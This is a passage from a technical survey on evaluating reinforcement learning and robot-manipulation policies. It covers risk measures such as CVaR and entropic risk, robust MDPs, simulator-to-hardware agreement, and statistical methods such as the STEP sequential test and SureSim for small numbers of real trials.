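A common way to account for risk is to add a multiple of the variance to the mean cost, but this can produce absurd rankings. Suppose one policy always costs 50 and another costs 0 or 40 with equal probability. The second has a lower cost in every episode, but its mean is 20 and its variance is 400, so with a multiple of 0.1 it scores 20 + 40 = 60, worse than the first policy's 50. As *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) explains, lowering every possible cost can worsen the score if it also increases the variance. CVaR does not have this flaw, because lowering every cost can never raise the average of the worst ones.

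Entropic risk uses an exponential to give expensive episodes more weight. For costs, it is

(1/β) log E[exp(βC)]

where a larger positive β means more aversion to risk. For small β, this is close to the mean plus β/2 times the variance. In the example with 90 episodes at 0 and ten at 100, the mean is 10, and entropic risk is about 16 with β = 0.01 and 77 with β = 0.1. As β grows, it approaches 100, the worst cost.

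Entropic risk takes every episode into account, whereas CVaR has a sharp cutoff at α. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori et al., 2026) favors entropic risk partly because CVaR is hard to optimize over a sequence of decisions. But β is harder for readers of an evaluation to interpret than α. "The worst 10% of episodes" is easy to understand, while the effect of β = 0.1 depends on the units of cost. If the evaluator counted cost in tenths of a point, the same β would represent a much stronger aversion to risk.

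Spectral risk measures are a broader family that includes CVaR. The evaluator orders the outcomes from best to worst and takes a weighted average, in which a worse outcome never has less weight than a better one. CVaR is the special case that gives equal weight to the worst fraction α and none to the rest. (It is also the highest mean cost that reweighting the episodes can produce if no episode may become more than 1/α times as likely, which makes it a worst case over altered models.)

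Ignoring the other episodes causes what researchers call "blindness to success". If two policies have the same worst 10% of returns, they have the same CVaR at 10%, even if one does far better the rest of the time. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) addresses this with other spectral measures, such as a mixture of the mean and CVaR. In the 90-and-10 example, an equal mixture gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55. The problem is less serious in Safety-Gymnasium, where evaluators apply CVaR to cost and report return separately.

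### Risk over a whole episode and risk at each step

So far, CVaR has described the total cost of an episode. Another approach applies the risk measure afresh at every step, to the costs that could still follow. Writing ρ for the risk measure and C₀, C₁, C₂ for the costs of successive steps, the two versions are:

whole-episode risk = ρ(C₀ + C₁ + C₂ + …)

stepwise risk = ρ(C₀ + ρ(C₁ + ρ(C₂ + …)))

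*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* illustrates the difference between whole-episode and stepwise CVaR with two random steps, each of which follows branch A or branch B with equal probability. The four possible paths are equally likely, and the two with the highest costs have costs of 4 and 2. With α at 50%, the whole-episode CVaR is the average of those two costs, which is 3. The stepwise CVaR is 4, the cost of following branch A twice, because it assumes the worse half of the possibilities at each step.

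The two versions of CVaR can therefore rank policies differently. Suppose a second policy always incurs a cost of 3.5. It is worse than the random policy by whole-episode CVaR (3.5 against 3) but better by stepwise CVaR (3.5 against 4).

Stepwise risk builds up over an episode because it counts the bad outcome at every step. If an episode had ten such steps and A were always the worse branch, the stepwise CVaR would be the cost of following A all ten times, which happens once in 1,024 episodes. The stepwise measure is therefore very cautious and hard to relate to a budget for the whole episode.

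Du, Wang and Huang (2022) argue in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that such caution is appropriate when a catastrophe is unacceptable at any moment. Their example is an unmanned helicopter whose controls might fail at any step, so it should never be in a position where a failure would cause a crash. They consider whole-episode CVaR more suitable for fields such as finance, where a bad outcome is expensive but not fatal.

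Whole-episode CVaR has a difficulty of its own, which is that the best action can depend on past luck. An equivalent formula for CVaR shows why:

CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over η of η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/α

The η that achieves the minimum is the VaR. A policy that minimizes CVaR must therefore minimize the average amount by which total cost exceeds this threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 20, and near the end of an episode the robot can either accept a guaranteed cost of 10 or take a gamble with a 25% chance of a cost of 30 and no cost otherwise. If it has already incurred a cost of 10, the guaranteed option brings the total to 20, with no excess. The gamble brings the total to 40 a quarter of the time, for an average excess of 5, so the guaranteed option is better. If the robot has already incurred 20, the guaranteed option adds an excess of 10 and the gamble adds 7.5 on average, so the gamble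 is better. Moghimi and Ku describe the same pattern, in which a policy becomes more cautious after good luck.

A policy that minimizes whole-episode CVaR may therefore have to depend on the cost so far as well as the current state. Under stepwise CVaR, the best action depends only on the current state, which makes planning easier. But stepwise CVaR is harder to measure, because it depends on all the possible outcomes at each step, and episode totals don't include that information.

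Many training methods predict the distribution of future returns and, at each step, choose the action whose prediction has the best CVaR. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) credits Lim and Malik (2022) with showing that the resulting policy is optimal for neither whole-episode nor stepwise risk. A policy trained with CVaR may therefore still do badly in its worst episodes. In Tetteh and Fleming's tests, WCSAC penalized its own estimate of the worst 10% of future costs during training, but its CVaR on Hopper averaged 180 over three seeds, seven times the budget.

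### Choosing α and estimating the tail

The choice of α is a value judgment that can determine whether a policy passes. The policy that incurs a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes has a CVaR of 100 at the 10% level, 50 at the 20% level and 25 at the 40% level. An evaluator would accept it when averaging the worst 40% of episodes but reject it when averaging the worst 10%.

Holding the tail to the same budget of 25 as the mean is also a choice, and a strict one. If the cost stands for scuffed paint, 100 scuffs in one episode may be no worse than one scuff in each of 100 episodes, in which case the mean is enough. But if it stands for seconds spent too close to a person, many people would want a separate limit on the worst episodes. Reporting CVaR at several levels lets readers apply their own standard.

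Another objection is that CVaR at 10% uses only ten of every 100 test episodes. In repeated tests of the 90-and-10 policy, the number of bad episodes would have a standard deviation of 3. With fewer than ten, the worst tenth includes some zero-cost episodes and the estimate falls below 100, but with ten or more it stays at 100. The estimate would be too low in about 45% of tests and never too high, so it would average about 88. Averaging over several training runs reduces the noise but does not remove this bias.

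The finding that navigation tails were too large holds despite the bias, since the true values are probably even larger. The bias matters more for policies that passed narrowly and for comparisons between methods with similar tails. Evaluators who need more precision can easily run more episodes in a simulator; with 10,000, the worst tenth would contain 1,000. If they only have data recorded from another policy, the tail may contain very few useful episodes.

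The last objection is that no tail measure can reflect a failure that never occurred in the test. Running more episodes would eventually reveal a rare failure but would hardly change CVaR at 10%. If a failure happens once in 10,000 episodes and has a cost of 1,000, and all other episodes have zero cost, the exact CVaR at 10% is 0.0001 × 1,000 / 0.1 = 1, far below the budget of 25. The result is low because CVaR averages the failure with many more harmless episodes. An evaluator concerned about such a failure would need a far smaller α or a direct estimate of its probability.

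## Cart-pole with changed physics: the worst case over a set of models

In the Safety-Gymnasium tests, each policy ran in the same kind of simulator it was trained in. If the real physics differs, a policy can do worse than it did in even its worst simulated episodes. One way to check for this is to run the policy in several versions of the simulator with different physics and judge it by the worst result. CartPole is convenient for such tests because its physics depends on only a few numbers, such as the pole's length.

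In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022) trained controllers on a pole of length 0.5 and tested them, with no further training, on poles from 0.2 to 0.8. The risk-neutral controllers maximized average return. The others used entropic risk with returns in place of costs, so a negative β gives more weight to poor episodes (risk-averse) and a positive β to good ones (risk-seeking).

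The experiment trained policies with two algorithms, REINFORCE and an actor-critic method, using ten seeds for each. REINFORCE updates the policy after each episode, while the actor-critic method also learns to predict returns and updates the policy at every step.

At the training pole length of 0.5, the controllers had similar average returns. At other lengths, the worst 10% of returns fell quickly for the risk-neutral REINFORCE controllers, and fell as the pole got longer for the risk-neutral actor-critic controllers. The risk-averse controllers were the most robust, and the risk-seeking ones were also somewhat more robust than the risk-neutral ones. An evaluator who compared only the averages at the training length would have missed these differences.

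With ten trained policies per method, one fragile policy could account for the entire worst tenth of returns, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The advantage also varied by task, and on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing itself up, the risk-averse actor-critic controllers were more robust only when the changes in length were small.

### The robust value of a policy

The robust value of a policy is the lowest value it has under any model in a stated set:

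J_robust(π) = the minimum over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P)

A model P gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under P, and the uncertainty set 𝒫 contains every model the evaluator considers plausible.

With a single unknown, such as pole length, an evaluator can run the policy at a range of lengths and take the lowest average return. Each length needs many episodes, because the lowest of several noisy averages is usually too low. If a controller were equally good at 13 lengths and each average had a standard error of 5 points, the lowest average would be about 8 points below the true value.

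Trying every model is impossible when there are many unknowns. 100 uncertain probabilities with ten candidate values each give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002; journal version 2005) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) introduced a method that finds the worst case one state at a time.

### The robust Bellman equation

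The ordinary Bellman equation calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. For a fixed policy, it is

v(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) [r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The robust version uses the worst transition probabilities that the uncertainty set allows in each state:

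v(s) = the minimum over Pₛ in 𝒫ₛ of Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ Pₛ(s′|a) [r(s,a,s′) + γv(s′)]

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes this as a game in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities to keep the policy's return low. To solve the equation, an evaluator starts with any guess for the values, calculates the right-hand side for every state and uses the results as the next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9, 44 rounds remove at least 99% of it.

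Solving a similar equation that also maximizes over actions gives the policy with the best robust value. In Iyengar's tests, solving it iteratively took about twice as long as solving the ordinary problem when there were 500 states, and nearly five times as long when there were 2,000.

### Why the errors must be independent across states

The equation gives the exact robust value if the adversary can combine any allowed choice in one state with any allowed choices in the others. This property is called rectangularity because a rectangle likewise contains every combination of an x from one range and a y from another.

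Pole length violates this condition because one number affects the physics in every state. Suppose an episode has two stages. With a short pole, a controller gets through the first stage with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. With a long pole, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9. The controller completes the episode with probability 0.45 on either pole. But a state-by-state worst-case calculation uses the long pole in the first stage and the short pole in the second, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Getting that result would require swapping the poles halfway through the episode.

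The calculated value is a safe lower bound because the enlarged set still contains both real poles, but it may be low enough to make an evaluator reject a good controller. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that the strictest form of rectangularity, in which the adversary chooses separately for every state and action, can produce overly conservative policies. A weaker form requires the adversary's choices to be independent only between states.

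Iyengar argues that whether independence is realistic depends on how quickly conditions change. On a road network, traffic may well have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction. In a data network, a message may return to the same node so quickly that conditions have barely changed.

Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, even deciding whether a fixed policy's robust value is below a given number can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The proof uses a map of n towns connected by one-way roads. The policy earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in the starting town, so the adversary tries to keep it away for as long as possible. The adversary can't choose the roads out of each town independently, because for each town, the probabilities of arriving there from all the towns must add up to 1. The robust value reaches its lowest possible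 level, 1/(1 − γⁿ), only if some route visits every town once before returning to the start. Deciding whether such a route exists is a well-known NP-hard problem. This difficulty does not affect the pole experiment, because an evaluator can test many lengths.

### Two controllers and two poles

The average and the worst case can favor different controllers. The following scores are invented.

| Controller | Normal pole | Long pole | Average if 10% of poles are long | Worst case |
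|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 40 | 184 | 40 |
| B | 180 | 150 | 177 | 150 |

If long poles have probability p, A averages 200 − 160p and B averages 180 − 30p. A has the higher average when p is below 20/130, or about 0.154, and B does when p is above that. B has the better worst case however small p is, as long as the set includes long poles.

CVaR, the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes, gives results between these extremes. With α = 0.5 and 10% long poles, A's worst half is the 10% of cases with long poles plus 40% with normal poles. Its CVaR is (0.1 × 40 + 0.4 × 200) / 0.5 = 168. B's is (0.1 × 150 + 0.4 × 180) / 0.5 = 174, so B is now ahead.

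The same numbers come from a worst-case calculation in which no pole's probability may more than double. The adversary raises the probability of a long pole from 0.1 to 0.2, which gives A an average of 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 40 = 168 and B an average of 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 150 = 174. In general,

CVaR_α(X) = the minimum over Q of E_Q[X], where Q(ω) ≤ P(ω)/α for every outcome ω

P gives the original probabilities and Q gives the altered ones. B overtakes A when α falls below 0.65, because the probability of a long pole can then rise above 0.154. At α = 0.1 or less, the adversary can make every pole long, so CVaR equals the worst case.

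This example treats each controller's score on a given pole as fixed. When evaluators apply CVaR to the returns of whole episodes, the adversary can multiply the probability of any episode by at most 1/α. With α = 0.5, an adversary that doubles the probability of a gust at the first step cannot make anything that follows the gust more likely. Grand-Clément points out that the allowed changes therefore depend on what has already happened, which breaks rectangularity. Applying CVaR at each step restores rectangularity, but it also lets the adversary multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at every step.

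### Entropic risk and KL divergence

Entropic risk also corresponds to a worst case, but the adversary pays a penalty for changing the probabilities instead of facing a fixed limit:

−(1/λ) log E_P[exp(−λX)] = the minimum over Q of E_Q[X] + (1/λ) KL(Q‖P)

The constant λ is positive and equals −β in the pole experiment. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(ω) log(Q(ω)/P(ω)), measures how far Q is from P and is zero when they are the same. A larger λ lowers the penalty for moving Q away from P, so the measure puts more weight on bad outcomes.

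With λ = 0.01, the adversary's best response to controller A is to raise the probability of a long pole from 0.1 to about 0.355. This lowers A's average to about 143, and the penalty adds back about 23.5, for a total of about 167. The same calculation for B gives about 177.

A related measure, entropic value at risk (EVaR), sets a fixed limit on the divergence. In *EVaR Optimization for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ni and Lai give this limit as −ln α and argue that it defines nearby models more naturally than CVaR's cap on each probability. EVaR is more cautious than CVaR at the same α. With α = 0.5, the adversary can raise the probability of a long pole to about 0.58, which gives A about 108 and B about 163.

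These results help explain why risk-averse training might make a controller robust to changed physics. Noorani and colleagues also prove a lower bound on a risk-averse policy's probability of a good return when the test conditions are within a given KL divergence of the training conditions. But the bound does not strictly apply to the pole experiment, so the robustness of the risk-averse controllers there is an experimental finding. Standard CartPole has no randomness in its physics, so a longer pole produces sequences of states that are impossible with the original pole, and the KL divergence between the test and training conditions is infinite.

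CVaR has the same limitation, because an adversary that only reweights simulated episodes cannot create an episode that the simulator never produces. An evaluator has to simulate a longer pole to find out what happens with one.

### Testing algorithms on a family of tasks

Changing the physics can also change which training algorithm looks best. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created 576 versions of CartPole by varying the pole length, cart and pole masses, force and gravity. They trained a new policy for each version, so the study compares algorithms and does not test whether a single policy still works when the physics changes.

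On the standard version, all four algorithms had a perfect score of 1.0. Across the family, PPO solved 61% of the versions optimally and TRPO solved 56%, while DQN and ARS (a random-search method) did significantly worse. On a pendulum task with 180 versions, TRPO looked best on the standard version, but SAC was best overall.

Jayawardana and colleagues found a larger reversal in traffic-signal control. They compared four learned controllers with two conventional ones, a tuned timetable and a simple rule called max pressure. The test covered 164 intersections based on data from Salt Lake City, with more weight given to common types. They measured average delay per vehicle, scaled so that an untuned fixed timetable scored 1 and lower was better. On the single intersection used for the earlier benchmark result, a learned controller called IPPO scored 0.84. Across the city it scored 1.7, the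 worst of the six, and both conventional controllers beat all four learned ones. They caution that this is evidence against testing on one intersection, not against using reinforcement learning for traffic signals.

Training on every version takes a lot of computation, so the researchers tried grouping similar versions and training on one from each group. This gave reasonably accurate traffic results when the number of groups was half the number of intersections, which still requires about 80 training runs per algorithm. They also recommend performance profiles, because a weighted average can hide the versions where a method does badly.

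### How large the set should be

The main objection to worst-case evaluation is that the result depends on which models the evaluator includes. A very large set makes every policy look bad. In the CartPole family, all four algorithms struggled on nearly 17% of the versions, so their worst scores would be little help in deciding which was best. Some versions had a pole ten times the usual length or about a hundredth of Earth's gravity, conditions that few real carts will encounter. But a small set can omit the error that matters. If Noorani and colleagues had tested only lengths close to 0.5, they would probably have found little difference between the controllers.

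One solution is to base the set on data. Suppose an engineer measures 100 poles and finds ten long ones. A standard 95% confidence interval for the proportion of long poles is about 5.5% to 17.4%. At the upper end, A averages 172 and B averages 175, so B has the better worst case. If the engineer measures 1,000 poles and finds 100 long ones, the interval narrows to about 8.3% to 12.0%. At 12.0%, A averages 181 and B averages 176, so A is better even in the worst case.

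An earlier paper, also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, applies this idea to whole models. It uses recorded experience to construct a set of models that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains the true model, the policy's real value is at least its robust value, because the robust value is the minimum over the set. This lower bound therefore holds with at least 95% probability, even if someone used the same data to choose the policy.

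This argument requires the estimates for all the states to be right at the same time. With 500 states and independent 95% intervals, there is almost no chance that every interval contains the truth. A standard correction raises the confidence for each state to 99.99%, but this widens the intervals and lowers the robust value. The problem is worst for rare states, which have little data.

Iyengar measured how much this caution reduced reward on randomly generated problems in which a policy had to decide when to stop and collect a reward. With sets based on 95% confidence regions, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary policy under the estimated model, but its worst-case value was more than 2.5 times as high. The loss seems modest, but the worst-case comparison favors the robust policy, which was designed to have the best worst case over that same set. Iyengar did not measure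 either policy's performance under the true model, which would show whether the caution was worthwhile.

Confidence regions also cover only errors that the model can represent. More measurements can narrow the range of possible pole lengths, but a simulator that models poles as rigid can't show what happens when a real pole bends, whichever length in that range it uses.

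## Robot arms: comparing simulated scores with trials on hardware

A cart-pole simulator needs only a few numbers, but whether a robot arm picks up a can depends on details that are hard to model. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* that slight variations in a long sequence of movements can change the outcome. If the gripper closes a few millimeters to one side, the can may tip over, and the robot then faces a different scene. Whether the can slips depends on its center of mass and on friction, which are slow and difficult to measure for every object. Many policies also choose their actions from camera images, so incorrect lighting or arm color in the simulation can change what a policy does even if the physics is correct.

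Most of the policies in this section learned by imitating recordings of people operating a robot, but the evaluation problem is the same as for reinforcement learning. If an episode earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a policy's expected return is its probability of success, however it learned. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that their test for comparing imitation policies also applies to reinforcement learning policies with such a reward.

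The training method can affect how far to trust a simulated score. A policy trained in a simulator may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, as the navigation agents did when they slid along walls, while a policy trained only on real recordings has had no chance to learn this.

### Matching a simulated scene to a real one

Li and colleagues created SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes based on two common robot setups, to test policies trained on real data. They wanted policies to rank in the same order in the simulator as on the real robot, and did not try to copy the real scenes exactly.

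The researchers first worked on the arm's movements, because the same command can move a simulated arm differently from the real one, depending on the stiffness and damping of its joints. They replayed commands from real recordings in the simulator and measured how far the gripper's position and angle strayed from the recorded path. A search program then adjusted the joint settings to reduce the error. Before this tuning, the simulated arm missed a Coke can that the real arm had picked up with the same commands, but afterwards it succeeded.

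Next, the researchers matched the simulated camera images to the real ones by placing a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copying real colors and textures onto the objects and the arm. In drawer tasks with three policies, matching the background and the drawer but not the arm caused larger ranking errors than matching nothing. Matching all three reduced the gap between real and simulated success rates from 27 percentage points to 14.

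One policy, Octo-Base, never picked up the can when the simulated arm had its original colors, but succeeded 29% of the time with one of the matched versions. To test whether the arm's appearance also mattered on hardware, the researchers wrapped the physical arm in gift paper. Octo-Base was more sensitive to the change than another policy, RT-1-X, as it had been in simulation.

Exact simulator values for friction and mass mattered less for these tasks. Plausible changes to them altered success rates by up to 15%, but the simulator still ranked the policies well. The tasks mostly involved rigid objects, so this finding may not extend to cloth or cables.

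### Correlation and the size of ranking errors

Li and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the real and simulated success rates follow a straight line, with 1 meaning a perfect upward line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the simulator's ranking errors are:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × 1[the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order]

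Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The formula finds the worst ranking error involving each of the N policies, measured by the difference in real success rates, and averages these errors, so a lower value is better.

The following success rates are invented.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
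| A | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 75% | 35% | 45% |

Each simulator puts one pair in the wrong order. X reverses B and C, whose real success rates differ by only 5 points, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3, or about 0.03. Y reverses A and B, which differ by 50 points, so its MMRV is about 0.33. Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order, is 0.5 for both. Pearson's r is 0.97 for X and −0.30 for Y.

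X has a high correlation even though it shows B's 70% success rate as 40%. A simulator that halved every success rate would have a perfect r of 1 and a perfect MMRV of 0. This kind of error can arise when a flaw, such as unfamiliar-looking images, affects every policy similarly. The ranking may be all a researcher needs to choose between two versions of a policy, but a factory that needs an arm to succeed 95% of the time also needs an accurate success rate.

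For six policies on three groups of tasks, SIMPLER had an average r of 0.92 and an MMRV of 0.056. A version that averaged results over many random backgrounds, lights and textures did worse, with an r of 0.78 and an MMRV of 0.143. This average also differs from a robust value, which would take the worst result across the altered scenes. Researchers often judge imitation policies by how closely their actions match held-out recordings, but this predicted real success much less well, with an r of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375.

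A high correlation is easier to achieve when the policies differ greatly. Li and colleagues included one policy from the start of its training, which any useful simulator should rank near the bottom. When policies have similar real success rates, small random differences can change r a lot, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains.

### Learned video models as test environments

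Building a SIMPLER scene takes manual work. Since 2025, many researchers have instead tested policies in world models, programs that learn from recordings to predict what happens next. A video world model uses the current camera images and the robot's next movement to generate the images that should follow. The policy responds to the generated images with another movement, and the process repeats. A person or a vision-language model then scores the video as a success or failure. *WorldGym*, an early system of this kind, needs only a first image from the real robot to begin a test.

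*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight versions of a Google DeepMind policy on a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The video model ranked the versions accurately but understated their success rates. The researchers also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, distracting toys or new backgrounds, then recreated the edited scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success most and distracting toys least. Across these types of change, r was 0.86 and MMRV was 0.06.

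Researchers can also use edited images to look for failures that would be dangerous to provoke on a real robot. In one generated video, the policy received the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers reproduced both failures on the real robot with props. The video model also produced errors, such as an object appearing from nowhere, and each episode lasted only eight seconds.

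Some later papers report much closer agreement. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a world model predicted the success rates of six policies over 90 matched sessions each, with an r of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. But the model received each policy's action sequence in advance, so the policies never had to respond to generated images. The test therefore leaves out errors that can build up when a wrong image changes the policy's next movement, which then produces another wrong image.

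*RoboWorld* (2026) includes this feedback. Eight policies acted on generated images, and their ranking closely matched a leaderboard from real robots. Agreement improved with more trials. The whole test took 100 hours of computation on an H100 chip. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.88 for a varied group of policies, with 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy.

World models can also make policies look too successful. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that models often predicted success for grasps that failed. For the baseline models, the predicted success rate was about 0.087 + 0.919 × the correct rate, so a policy that succeeded 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. An improved model reduced the average error from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1. The correct rates came from a physics simulator, so the result doesn't show how large the errors would be on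 hardware. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used a real robot and found that both of its world models made the tasks too easy, although it ran only five real trials per policy and task. The Google DeepMind model made policies look less successful than they were, so no single correction would suit every world model.

A simulator can predict a policy's overall success rate accurately and still be wrong about when the policy fails. In one case from *WorldFailBench* (2026), moving a basket made a policy's success rate collapse, but the world model still predicted a high rate. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. High agreement between simulated and real scores on past policies is therefore weaker evidence about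 a policy that behaves very differently.

### How little twenty trials can show

The real success rates used to check a simulator are uncertain. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) reports that most robot studies evaluate a policy with only about 20 to 40 real trials.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. The estimated success rate is 90%, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A robot with a true rate of 68% would succeed 18 or more times only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99% would succeed 18 or fewer times about 2% of the time. With 63 successes in 70 trials, the interval narrows to about 80% to 96%. Narrowing the interval to about two points on either side of 90% takes roughly 1,000 trials.

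Comparing two policies is harder, because both results are uncertain. If one succeeds in 18 of 20 trials and the other in 14 of 20, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.24, so this gap of 20 percentage points is weak evidence that the first policy is better.

These calculations also assume that the trials are independent and that their scenes are a random sample of the conditions of interest. Twenty trials with the same cup in the same place provide little information about other cups.

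### Stopping when two policies can be told apart

An evaluator who finds no clear difference after 20 trials may want to run 20 more and test again. With an ordinary statistical test, this raises the risk of a false positive, because each extra test could show a significant difference by chance. Testing roughly bell-shaped results at five equally spaced points, using the 5% level each time, gives an overall false positive rate of about 14%.

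Snyder and colleagues designed a sequential test, STEP, that lets the evaluator check the results after every pair of trials. Before starting, the evaluator chooses the acceptable false-positive rate, such as 5%, and the maximum number of trials. After each pair, the evaluator counts each policy's successes so far and applies a precomputed rule that maps the two totals to one of three decisions: declare the new policy better, declare the old policy better, or continue.

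To create the rule, STEP spreads the allowed 5% chance of a false positive evenly over the planned trials. For each trial number, it selects as many pairs of totals for stopping as it can while keeping the accumulated chance within the amount allowed so far. It checks this limit for a range of success rates the two policies might share, because the evaluator does not know the true rates.

Snyder and colleagues applied STEP to several comparisons for which they already had a full set of trials.

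| Comparison | Success rates in the full set | Trials per policy in the full set | Trials per policy before STEP stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, less and more training | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Carrot on a plate, more and fewer distractors | 59% and 68% | 100 | No decision |
| Carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
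| Eggplant in a basket, simulated | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stacking cubes, simulated | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

The simulated comparisons used a stricter false-positive rate of 1%. In the carrot comparisons, "no decision" does not mean the success rates are equal. The researchers calculated that if the true rates matched the measured ones, a confident decision would take up to about 500 trials per policy.

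When the difference between two policies is large, raising the maximum number of trials delays the decision only slightly. In the towel comparison, raising it from 50 to 500 moved the decision from 19 trials to 23. Another sequential method, which needs no maximum, took 329 trials to distinguish the cube-stacking policies, compared with 225 for STEP. STEP works only with success or failure, so it cannot use partial credit for a robot that grasps an object and then drops it.

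### Combining simulated and real trials

A sequential test can avoid unnecessary hardware trials, but it does not use the thousands of trials that a simulator can provide. SureSim, a method by Badithela and colleagues, combines simulated and hardware trials. It uses a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference to correct the simulator's average error with a few hardware trials.

Let Y be a policy's real score in a randomly chosen scene and F its score in the simulated version of that scene. The policy's average real score is

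E[Y] = E[F] + E[Y − F]

This is true however inaccurate the simulator is, because the two F terms cancel out. The evaluator can estimate the first part from N simulated scenes, and the second from n other scenes tested both in the simulator and on the robot:

estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ Fⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Fᵢ)

Suppose the policy averages 80% in 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 paired scenes, it averages 78% in the simulator and 66% on the robot. The correction is 66 − 78 = −12 points, so the combined estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%. This equals 66 + (80 − 78). The method raises the real average by two points because the 50 paired scenes were slightly harder than usual in the simulator.

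The combined estimate is more precise only if the simulator can tell which scenes are harder. When the two sets of scenes are independent, its variance is

σ_F²/N + (σ_Y² + σ_F² − 2ρσ_Yσ_F)/n

Here σ_Y and σ_F are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and ρ is the correlation between them in the paired scenes. With enough simulations, the first term almost disappears. The variance of the real trials alone is σ_Y²/n, so the simulator helps if

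ρ > σ_F/(2σ_Y)

If simulated and real scores have equal standard deviations, their correlation must exceed 0.5 for the combined estimate to have lower variance than an estimate from the real trials alone. With a correlation of 0.8, 40 paired trials are as precise as 100 real trials alone. With a correlation of zero, the combined estimate has twice the variance of the real-only estimate.

ρ compares the scores of one policy in different scenes, while the correlation Li and colleagues measured compares the average scores of several policies. A simulator might rank policies almost perfectly and still fail to predict which objects a particular policy will drop.

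Badithela and colleagues tested the method with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. In one experiment, they took a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate and scored its attempts with other objects, giving partial credit for a grasp. The correlation between simulated and hardware scores was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects to 60 paired ones reduced the average width of the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.160, which reduced the number of hardware trials needed by about a quarter. With a second policy, π₀, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction in trials was about a fifth.

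The researchers then removed one of the four starting positions from the π₀ test, the one with the lowest success rates. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and the combined method no longer beat real trials alone. The removed position was also difficult in simulation, but the simulator could not predict the smaller differences that remained. Running more simulations would not have helped, because it reduces only the first term of the variance.

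An evaluator can guard against a poor simulator by giving its scores less weight when they correlate weakly with hardware results. Badithela and colleagues tested one such method, control variates, and found that its confidence intervals could contain the true value less often as the number of simulations grew. SureSim keeps its stated confidence level even with small samples, but it assumes that the paired scenes and the extra simulated scenes represent the same range of conditions. The extra objects in these experiments came from a library of 3D models, not from the collection of real objects. If the library objects were easier to pick up, the estimate would be too high, and the paired trials would not correct it.

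*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same estimator for delicate manipulation tasks. It calculates one confidence interval for the simulated average and another for the correction, then adds them. It assigns most of the allowed error to the correction, because the correction depends on far fewer trials.

### Sharing robots between laboratories

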